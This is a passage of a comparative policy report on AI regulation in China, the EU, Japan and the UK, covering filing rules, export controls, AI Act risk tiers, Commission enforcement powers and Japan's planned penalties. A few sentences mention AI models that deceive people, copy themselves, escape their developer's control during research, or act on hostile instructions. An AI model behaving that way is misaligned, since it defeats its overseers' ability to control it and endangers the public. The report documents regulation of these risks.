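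The proposed controls are looser for publishing weights for anyone to download than for selling them to one customer. They do not cover technology that is already public, and new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry says would allow export almost as soon as the developer files. Its spokesperson also justified the controls as a way to keep dangerous tools from what Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* calls "non-state actors or malicious entities". For general models, this aim is hard to reconcile with the looser treatment of open releases, because a criminal can download published weights as easily as a researcher can.

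The draft makes more sense as industrial policy than as security policy. Open releases have helped Chinese developers gain users and trust around the world, and licensing private transfers would let the state monitor who acquires the technology behind those releases. ChinaTalk likewise treats the controls on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property, and those on cyberattack tools mainly as a security measure. The security argument is stronger for the proposed ban on malicious-code technology, which does not qualify for automatic licences.

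### How far the state is in control

"Direct state control" is a good description of how China handles the launch of a public chatbot. Officials set the standard and can change it without a new statute. They check the company's own assessment and can keep the service off the market before anyone is harmed. Legally this is a filing, not a licence, partly because Chinese ministries generally can't create licences through their own rules. In practice there is little difference for a company, which must wait for a filing number before it launches. The Straits Times calls the arrangement a "licencing regime".

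Courts add little restraint. A company can in principle ask for an administrative review or sue, but an informal request for more changes gives it no clear decision to challenge. A developer that needs the same office's goodwill for its next model also has good reason to make the changes.

"State control" is a less accurate label for how the rules are made. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how scholars, companies and competing ministries shape them alongside Party ideology. For example, the CAC's April draft of the 2023 measures would have covered research and development and required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of language models could have guaranteed. By July the CAC had exempted research and asked only for effective steps to improve accuracy.

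Legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the 2023 measures and local AI laws give the public little protection and mainly signal the state's support to industry. Local governments also have reasons to be lenient. Shanghai and Shenzhen both passed regulations to promote the AI industry in 2022, and Shenzhen's allow companies to try out some low-risk products before a national standard exists. A provincial CAC office may therefore be examining a company that the local government worked hard to attract.

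Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024), on Chinese regulation of technology companies, describes long periods of lax enforcement followed by sudden, severe crackdowns. On this account, the central government has real power but uses it irregularly. Enforcement may change with the leadership's priorities, so the written rules are a poor guide to the risk a company faces.

Some newer evidence suggests steadier control. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reports that AI enforcement intensified markedly in late 2025, but its examples include newly announced filings, which show that companies complied but don't show how often officials punished those that didn't. The 2026 measures on AI companions are also harder to describe as only a signal to industry, because they forbid a product that companies could profitably sell to teenagers. Even officials still see coordination as a problem. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo,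 2026) reports that on the day the measures took effect, a deputy head of a state standards institute called for more detailed supervisory rules and better cooperation between departments.

The evidence fits a system in which control is centralised at public release and looser before and after. Beijing can stop a given chatbot, and the Manus case suggests that it can act against a company that has left the country. But the rules are negotiable, provinces do much of the daily work, and companies write the first draft of nearly every assessment.

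### Content and catastrophic risk

The filing system was built mainly to control the content that models produce for the public. Its tests measure how often a model's answers are unacceptable, and a pass mark of 90% allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That rate may be tolerable for offensive or inaccurate text, where each answer does limited damage, but it would not guard against a model that produces one competent set of instructions for a biological weapon.

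TC260's 2024 document urged providers to watch for long-term dangers, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these. The committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons in more detail, but it is voluntary. The filing rules do not require developers to measure such abilities before training a larger model or using it internally.

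Filing could still help reduce catastrophic risk. Officials already examine models before launch, know who provides them and can suspend a service, so they could add tests for dangerous capabilities without first creating a new regulator. But because internal work is exempt from filing, the tests would come too late for a model that escaped its developer's control and caused harm during research.

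The draft export list comes closer to setting limits on dangerous capabilities. It would ban the export of automated malicious code and require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. A developer in China could still build and keep the same tools without an export licence.

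## Risk tiers set by statute in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, was the first comprehensive law on AI and applies directly in all 27 member states. It classifies AI systems by purpose, and national authorities supervise most of them. It classifies general-purpose models separately, largely by capability, and the European Commission supervises all of these models.

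### Four tiers for systems

| Tier | Examples | Main duties | Start date | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring; reading workers' emotions from their faces | Nobody may sell or use the system | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| High risk | Ranking job applicants; AI safety components in medical devices | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and an assessment before sale | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products | €15 million or 3% |
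| Limited risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, and label the content | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | None specific to the tier | – | – |

The higher of the two figures is the limit for a large company, and the lower one for a small company.

Even under a ban, a provider may have to judge whether its own safeguards are adequate before any official does. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the ban covers a general image generator only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

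Some AI falls outside the tiers. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act would not cover a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The scope of this second exclusion became controversial in 2026 after models caused damage during tests.

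### Who writes the list of high-risk uses

A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III, a list that covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services such as credit and public benefits
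- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and elections

The list is exhaustive. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that operates in one of these areas but not for a listed use is not high-risk under the annex.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wrote the list of high-risk uses. The Commission can add or remove uses by a delegated act, which is a rule it makes under a power the two legislators gave it. Either legislator can block the change within three months, or six if one asks for more time, and either can take the power back. The Commission can't add a ninth area this way, so covering AI that creates a serious danger outside the existing eight would require new legislation.

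Officials also influence the list by interpreting it. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines.

### A hiring tool from design to inspection

Suppose a small company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Annex III covers AI intended for recruiting or selecting people, so Parliament and the Council have already classified this use as high-risk.

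The company must then decide whether its own product has that use. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification depends on the intended purpose "as specified by the provider". The provider specifies this purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* points out that not all personnel software is high-risk. A program sold for ranking applicants clearly is, but one that only books interview rooms probably would not be.

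Under the draft guidelines, a hiring tool would stay in the same risk class even if a recruiter made the final choice, because human involvement can't change what a system is for. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, likewise tells employers that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a decision, even one made by a person.

The company might still try to claim an exemption. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

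1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review.
4. It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A feature that converts every CV to the same format could meet the first condition. The ranking tool could not qualify for the exemption, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling includes the automated use of personal data to predict how well someone will perform at work. The company also couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting the tool into one module that extracts qualifications and another that scores them, because under the draft guidelines, modules that jointly influence a decision count as a single system.

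A provider that claims an exemption documents its reasoning, enters the system in an EU database and starts selling, without advance approval from any official. A national authority can ask for the reasoning later, but it needs some cause to do so. The 2026 amendments kept the registration but removed the short summary of the provider's reasons from the entry, so outsiders will find it harder to spot a doubtful claim.

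A company that accepts that its hiring tool is high-risk still assesses the tool itself. It checks that it has managed the risks, used suitable data and made human oversight possible, and then declares that the tool complies. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, can currently require an outside assessor, and their providers may avoid one by fully applying the official technical standards. For AI in products, the older product law determines whether an outside assessor is required, so a medical device may get an independent check even though the hiring tool does not.

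Employers also have duties, including assigning competent people to oversee the tool. A city council would have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Commission is taking comments on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Which authority inspects the tool afterwards depends on who made the model inside it. If the company built the tool on another firm's model, the national market surveillance authority is responsible and can demand corrections or take the tool off the market. If a developer such as OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the amended Article 75 would make the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, alone responsible. A national authority that suspected a breach could only ask the AI Office to act, and the office would have four months to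 say whether it would.

### Late standards and later dates

These duties do not yet apply to the hiring tool. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation took effect six days earlier and moved the date for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

The main argument for delay is that the standards are not ready. The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are supposed to turn these into technical specifications, and a company that follows the finished standards is presumed to comply. EU lawmakers concluded that delays in finishing the standards and setting up national authorities would raise companies' costs too much to justify keeping the original date. Without common specifications,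 authorities in two countries could also reach opposite conclusions about the same hiring tool.

The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on classification and did not release a draft until 19 May, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. The consultation on that draft ended less than six weeks before the duties were due to begin. A small software company could reasonably complain that it faced fines under rules the authorities had not finished explaining.

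The argument that delay empties the law is strongest when applied to systems sold before the high-risk duties begin. The duties cover these systems only if their design later changes significantly. According to the amending regulation, this exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model. The hiring company could therefore sell its first copy in November 2027 and keep selling the unchanged tool to private employers for years without assessing it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the postponement extends it to products that enter the market during another sixteen months.

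A second postponement is also possible. The regulation urges the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time, but sets no consequence if they are late again. If they are, industry could repeat the argument that succeeded in 2026.

"Empties" is too strong for the Act as a whole, because the postponement did not cover the bans, the labelling duties or the rules for general-purpose models. The same amendments also added two bans and gave the AI Office more power over systems. Privacy and discrimination law still covers hiring. Tools built on language models also change often, and a significant redesign would bring them under the Act, though the provider is again the first to judge what counts as significant.

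However, the objection is persuasive for high-risk uses. Missing standards justify giving companies more time, but not exempting existing products indefinitely. A later deadline would have solved the same problem, as it does for systems that public authorities use.

### The presumption of systemic risk

Sorting AI systems by purpose works badly for a model that can write a poem, screen a job application or look for a software vulnerability. The Act therefore places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 53, they must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation duties are lighter for open-source developers, unless their model poses systemic risk.

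Article 55 places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission's concerns include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

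Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of knowing that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission can learn of a model well before anyone outside the company uses it.

A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk in its notification, but it has to show that the model, exceptionally, poses no such risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model keeps its classification. The provider therefore has to persuade the Commission, whereas the company with the hiring tool can exempt itself and answer any questions later.

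The Commission can also designate less heavily trained models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It considers factors such as a model's abilities and number of users. The provider of a designated model can request reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission may change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, subject to the same veto by Parliament or the Council, so it could address the rising number of models above the threshold without a new law.

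### A voluntary code for binding duties

Articles 53 and 55 give little detail on how much testing is enough. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that provides more, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk.

Companies choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the legal duties apply either way. The Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS, so it must show compliance another way. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate but, unlike following a harmonised standard, does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

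Under the safety chapter, each developer defines the levels of risk it will accept instead of meeting a common limit. It explains these levels to the AI Office and decides whether its model is within them. California's law also leaves this choice to developers, but in the EU the Commission can examine the model itself and demand further safeguards if it disagrees.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

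On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers over general-purpose models that range from requesting information to removing a model from the EU market.

| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The Commission needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it and if necessary to its source code | The information received is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
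| 93 | Request compliance, safeguards against a systemic risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; for safeguards, an evaluation must have raised serious and substantiated concern |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

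The European Commission's *Article 93* uses the word "request" even for a recall, but a provider that refuses a requested measure can be fined under Article 101. The fines also apply to a provider that withholds information or denies access for an evaluation. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

If a provider offers during talks with the AI Office to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make that promise binding and close the case. A company can challenge the Commission's decisions at the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

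All this falls short of a licensing system, because a developer doesn't have to wait for permission to release a model. The company still makes the first decision about release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, was describing that decision when she said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

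The Commission wants to depend less on developers for evidence. It is building secure test environments where it can examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### The training-data requests

The Commission first used Article 91 in late August 2026, to request information about training data and copyright, and about model safety. It later pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on safety. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the letters to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably more reliable, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the AI Office.

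The training-data letters concern the public summary that Article 53 requires. Copyright holders need it to find out whether a developer may have used their work, and privacy regulators need it to judge whether the data might include sensitive personal information. Providers fill in a template from the Commission. They have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before 2 August 2025, but newer models have needed one from the start.

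Leading developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no training data summary. The researchers graded five published summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and only the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, received top marks throughout. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that small teams can do the work. Large commercial developers may have a stronger motive not to publish, since a detailed summary could help someone sue them.

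According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent these letters to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined its informal talks on compliance. But according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier gave the same figure for both subjects together, so it is unclear how many companies received letters about their training data.

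The Commission didn't name the recipients. Regnier said the letters were "simple requests for information" and that talks with all the companies were continuing (TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*). The letters had a similar title, but Mondaq warns that a provider that ignores one or answers misleadingly risks the full fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

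Secrecy at this stage protects companies that may have done nothing wrong. It also prevents an author who wants to know whether a developer used a book from learning which developers the Commission is questioning. The new law requires the AI Office to publish its non-compliance decisions about the AI systems it supervises, but information requests come long before any such decision.

### The bodies and their staff

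| Body | Who belongs to it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission officials | Supervises general-purpose models and some systems built on them |
| AI Board | One representative of each member state | Coordinates national enforcement and advises the Commission |
| Scientific Panel | 60 independent experts | Advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks |
| Advisory Forum | Companies, civil society groups and academics | Advises the Board and the Commission |
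| CEN and CENELEC | National standards organisations | Write the technical standards |
| Notified bodies | Assessors that national authorities have designated | Check high-risk systems where the law requires an outsider |
| National authorities | Regulators in each member state | Inspect most AI systems, and can fine companies or remove products |

The AI Board, the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum can't order a company to do anything. The panel has the most influence because its alerts can lead the Commission to evaluate a model or designate it as a systemic risk. The panel and a new Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, give the AI Office outside expertise, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring it evidence that developers don't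 volunteer.

In the Act, "AI Office" means the Commission, not an independent agency. Because the Commission also conducts the EU's trade policy, enforcement is exposed to foreign pressure. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the Trump administration might treat action under the Act as an attack on American commercial interests. The administration had already objected when the Commission fined Google under a different law in July 2026.

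The office is also short of staff. In August 2026 Dagens PS cited a Commission official's figure of about 145 employees. The AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimated that only about 35 of them supervised the most capable models, while the article put the likely need at more than 150. Hiring is slow, partly because EU pay scales can't match those of AI companies. The amended Act provides for "adequate resources" for the office, but sets no figure and leaves funding to the ordinary budget process.

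The shortage of supervisors matters because much of the evidence comes from the companies. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in Dagens PS that the Commission might spend all its enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control and neglect the Act's other risks. With so few supervisors, the office will find it hard to address both concerns.

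National authorities will have to supervise most high-risk systems, including hiring tools from companies that don't make their own models. Member states were supposed to designate these authorities by 2 August 2025. The amending regulation cites their late establishment as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules, but does not give the number of countries that were ready. Once designated, an authority also needs staff who can tell whether a provider's exemption is justified. Where a country lacks such staff, the provider's own classification is likely to stand.

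## A coordinating law that relies on existing law in Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which the Diet (the country's parliament) passed in May 2025, mostly organises the government's own work on AI. It has no risk classes, so a company that sells a hiring tool in Japan doesn't have to classify it by risk. The ministries, regulators and police who enforce older laws still make the decisions that bind companies. In November 2026 a government panel proposed adding binding duties for the most capable models.

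### What the Act contains

Most of the Act's 28 articles give the state tasks such as supporting research, sharing computing facilities and training specialists. Under Article 1 of Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the purpose is to promote AI as a foundation for the country's economy and society. Article 3 calls for transparency because misuse can lead to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement.

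The Act created an Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, which the Prime Minister chairs and all other ministers belong to. The headquarters drafts a national "basic plan" for AI, which the cabinet approves, and coordinates the ministries that carry it out. It can request documents and explanations from public bodies and ask companies for help, but it can't order a company to do anything.

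Two articles deal with how companies behave. Under Article 7, anyone who develops, sells or uses AI in business "must cooperate" with the government's measures, while universities need only "endeavor" to cooperate. Article 16 directs the government to investigate cases in which someone has infringed people's rights by using AI for a wrongful purpose or in an inappropriate way. The government can then give guidance, advice or information, or "take other necessary measures".

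Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* suggests that the government may also publish the name of a company that violates its obligations. The government can do little more than that. The Act contains no licensing requirement or penalty, and the phrase about other measures doesn't let officials impose either, because in Japan they need a specific legal basis to restrict a private business. An official who thinks a new model is too dangerous can tell the developer so, but the developer can still release it.

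In December 2024 an expert panel advised the government to limit legal regulation to matters where it could not expect companies to act voluntarily, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). But the panel wanted a statutory basis for asking companies in Japan and abroad for information. The Cabinet Office, which serves as the headquarters' secretariat, describes the Act as an addition to the criminal code and the laws for particular industries. It said the government legislated because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and because much of the public was anxious about it.

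### Who makes the binding decisions

Since the Act has no sanctions, the authority over a given harm depends on which older statute covers it.

| Harm | Statute | Who enforces it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company misuses personal data in building or running a model | Act on the Protection of Personal Information | Personal Information Protection Commission | Recommendation, then an order; disobeying the order can cost a company up to ¥100 million (about $630,000) |
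| Someone sells or posts obscene AI images | Penal Code, Article 175 | Police, prosecutors and courts | Up to two years in prison, a fine of up to ¥2.5 million, or both |
| A company sells AI diagnostic software without the required approval | Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act | Health ministry, with prosecutors and courts for crimes | Up to three years in prison, a fine of up to ¥3 million, or both |

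Japan's existing law is strictest on medical software. A program for detecting tumours in scans is a medical device because of its purpose. The Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency reviews the evidence for higher-risk devices, and the manufacturer can't sell one until the health ministry approves it. Authorised private bodies certify many medium-risk devices, and the lowest-risk software is outside the law. For higher-risk devices, Japan therefore has the kind of prior control that the AI Promotion Act lacks.

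The privacy regulator usually acts later and more gently. In 2023, when Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, its Japanese counterpart warned OpenAI about collecting sensitive data. A company could also keep what it had earned from a violation if it stopped after a recommendation or order, Jiji Press reported when the government sent the Diet a bill to revise the law. The bill added a surcharge equal to those profits. After business groups warned that the surcharge could discourage companies from using data, the government limited it to large cases, such as the sale of more than 1,000 people's data for profit.

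The same bill reduced what the regulator can object to. It lets companies collect and share personal data without consent if they use it only for statistical analysis and AI development, according to *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development*. The Diet passed the bill on 10 July 2026, and it is due to take effect within two years. Opposition parties that voted against it argued that the change could disadvantage the public.

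Sexual images show how much can fall outside an old statute. Article 175 covers distributing obscene material or displaying it in public, but not making it for oneself. A picture altered to show a real woman in a bikini would probably not be obscene. She could sue whoever published it for defamation or infringing her rights in her own image, but she would first have to find that person. Article 175 was also written for people who distribute images, so it is harder to apply to a company whose model produces one at a user's request.

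If an AI agent carrying out a task for a user buys the wrong thing or fails to cancel a hotel booking, current law does not make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible. A government panel began studying this question on 24 November 2026 and hopes to report as early as the following June, according to *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability*.

### Guidelines and the AI Safety Institute

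The government relies on guidelines for conduct that no statute covers. Article 13 of the Act requires it to issue guidelines, and the headquarters adopted a general set on 19 December 2025. The communications and industry ministries jointly write the AI Guidelines for Business, which give companies more practical advice. An expert group began revising them on 30 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). The new version, due in March 2027, will cover AI agents and robots. The draft proposes separate advice for developers, providers and users on giving an agent as few permissions as possible and stopping it when it behaves abnormally.

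Companies can legally ignore the guidelines, but doing so can still affect their legal position. In December 2025 an expert panel at the communications ministry drafted a guideline on securing AI against information leaks and hostile instructions. Companies that adopt its measures are to receive legal protection more easily, according to マイナビニュース's *【総務省】AIの安全性確保へ指針案 事業者に情報漏えい対策要請* (2026). A company that ignored well-known official advice might also struggle to persuade a court that it took reasonable care.

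Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) provides technical expertise by evaluating models, collecting information on incidents and vulnerabilities, and helping to write safety guidance. It has no power to keep a model off the market. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that almost no such body could act on its own results. Under the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), AISI is to hire more technical staff and examine highly capable models for threats to national security. The plan also calls for a mechanism to feed AISI's findings into the ministries' rules and guidelines. For example, if a test of a medical model revealed a danger, the health ministry would be the body able to act on it.

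### The Act in practice

The cabinet approved the first basic plan on 23 December 2025. The plan aimed to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world" and called for the government to lead by example. About 180,000 public employees now have access to the state's own generative AI service. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had already asked for a fuller version of the plan on 19 December, according to the Cabinet Office.

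The draft revision came out on 19 June 2026. The Nation's *Japan seeks global alliance with developers to curb AI risks* reported that officials were by then also worried about AI-driven cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. In the final plan, dated 14 July, the government promises faster investigations under Article 16 and a review of the Act.

Japan rewrote its national AI policy in about seven months but left people outside government little time to comment. Companies value guidance for its speed, which comes partly from skipping the procedures that let them influence it. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained that the consultation on the draft lasted less than a week and asked for about a month. It had made a similar complaint about the December guidelines.

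In January 2026, the government opened an inquiry into xAI's chatbot Grok over sexualised images of real people, an early test of Article 16's approach. Officials could ask for an explanation and press for changes, but the Act gave them no power to make the company switch off the image feature. Article 175 did not apply well to many of the images.

The government's response to Mythos relied more on existing authority. It formed a task force for the financial sector, where a successful attack could spread quickly from one bank to others. Japan's financial regulator licenses banks and can order them to repair weak systems. It has no comparable authority over Anthropic, so it can make banks safer but can't restrict the model that makes attacks easier. The second basic plan extends this approach through the Project YATA-Shield package, which starts with fields such as finance and then applies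 the same measures to others. The package also includes alerting operators of critical infrastructure and using advanced AI to find flaws in government systems.

### Why companies might follow advice they can refuse

Japanese ministries have long steered companies through non-binding requests, known as administrative guidance (*gyōsei shidō*). The Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials to treat a company worse for refusing. But a company may depend on the same ministry for a licence, a subsidy or a public contract, and so be reluctant to refuse despite that protection. Officials can also embarrass a company by naming it publicly. Prabhakar and colleagues list public disclosure, along with guidance and information requests, among the tools that the AI Promotion Act uses instead of penalties.

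This is a plausible account of why guidance works, but the evidence from AI is mixed. In October 2026, members of the working group reviewing the Act said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 works in some respects and not in others (日本時事新聞, *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案*, 2026). A month later, the government's draft acknowledged that some providers had not cooperated with its inquiries, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026). The new surcharge on misuse of personal data also suggests that officials no longer expect recommendations and orders alone to deter the worst offenders.

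Guidance probably works best on companies that need something from a Japanese ministry, as domestic banks and telephone companies do every year. An American developer that sells a chatbot over the internet needs much less, and most leading models come from abroad. The draft does not name the providers that failed to cooperate, so it is unclear whether they were mainly foreign.

### Speed and expertise against the missing stop power

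The main advantages of the Japanese design are speed and expertise. A ministry can revise a guideline in months without waiting for the Diet, while the EU had to postpone its high-risk duties because the technical standards were late. Each decision also goes to people who know the field. The health ministry has assessed medical devices for decades, so it can judge the harm of a missed tumour without help from a new AI agency. Britain relies on its sector regulators for similar reasons.

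Supporters also expect companies to be more open with officials who are not trying to fine them. That argument is somewhat weaker now that the government has admitted that companies did not cooperate even when they faced no penalty.

Critics reply that no one can stop a model that no existing law prohibits. Suppose a developer releases a model that is very good at breaking into computers. Japanese law punishes the hacker who uses it, but the developer may have done nothing illegal. Members of the working group pointed out that industry laws apply close to the point of use, so they leave the development and testing of models unregulated. Article 16 does not help much either, because it concerns infringements that have already happened. The group considered whether the government should be able to demand a report when there is only a risk of harm.

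This objection is strong for cyberattacks and weapons, where the harm could be large and sudden and advice afterwards would be of little use, but weak for hiring, lending or medicine, where a regulator or court can usually act against the business that uses the AI. The government seems to have reached much the same view in November.

### The November 2026 proposal

The seven-member working group saw a strong need for binding law only where an AI exceeds a certain level of performance and the risk is one of a few specified kinds. Existing statutes and guidelines would continue to cover everything else. The specified risks include cyberattacks and terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026).

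A government panel published an outline of the bill on 27 November. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) suggests that the bill's drafters had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The bill would oblige providers of advanced services to block answers that help with such attacks and to tell the government about serious harm or a concrete risk of it. Providers might also have to verify the identity of users of models with strong hacking abilities. VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* adds that the reporting duty would include accidents in which the AI malfunctions.

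Enforcement would go in stages:

1. The government recommends a correction.
2. If the company ignores the recommendation without a valid reason, the government orders it to act.
3. If the company disobeys the order, it faces a penalty.

Refusing a demand for a report would also lead to a penalty. A company could not be punished simply for how it researched or used AI. The newspaper *Nikkei* reported a maximum fine of ¥100 million, but the outline gives no figure. A fine of that size would be smaller than California's maximum and far smaller than the EU's.

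The outline would move some authority from developers to the state. The government would decide which services are covered, probably using training computation and the number of users in Japan, and would put the technical details in guidelines that it can change as models improve. One member of the working group also wanted to test models' abilities, because the computation needed for a given ability is likely to fall. The government could also act before anyone is hurt. But none of the three stages requires approval before launch, so the developer would still initially decide whether to release a model. The outline doesn't settle whether officials may inspect a company's premises. AISI might carry out the technical investigations.

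The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Google and the Japanese arms of Anthropic and OpenAI. Some members warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law covered them. Others raised emergency orders and direct criminal penalties as options.

The government plans a public consultation and hopes to send the bill to the Diet in its ordinary session of 2027. The new duties would apply to foreign providers with users in Japan, but would be hard to enforce against those without an office there. OpenAI and Anthropic have Japanese offices that can receive an order, but a laboratory that publishes its model weights from abroad may not. The working group has not decided how to treat open models whose developer can't be identified. Some members warned that if Japan can't enforce the law abroad, its own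 companies would carry most of the burden.

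## Existing regulators and a testing institute in the United Kingdom

Like Japan, the United Kingdom leaves most decisions about AI to regulators that enforce existing laws. It also runs the AI Security Institute, a government laboratory that tests many of the most capable models before release, but only with the developers' consent. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to bind those developers by law, but its government has not introduced a bill.

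### Shared principles, separate regulators

A Conservative government set out the British approach in March 2023, in a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision

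The principles have no legal force of their own. A financial regulator can consider fairness when it applies financial law, but it can't fine a bank for breaching the white paper. Labour kept the arrangement after it won the 2024 election. It argues, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, that regulating AI by how people use it leaves room for innovation while each regulator handles the risks in its own sector.

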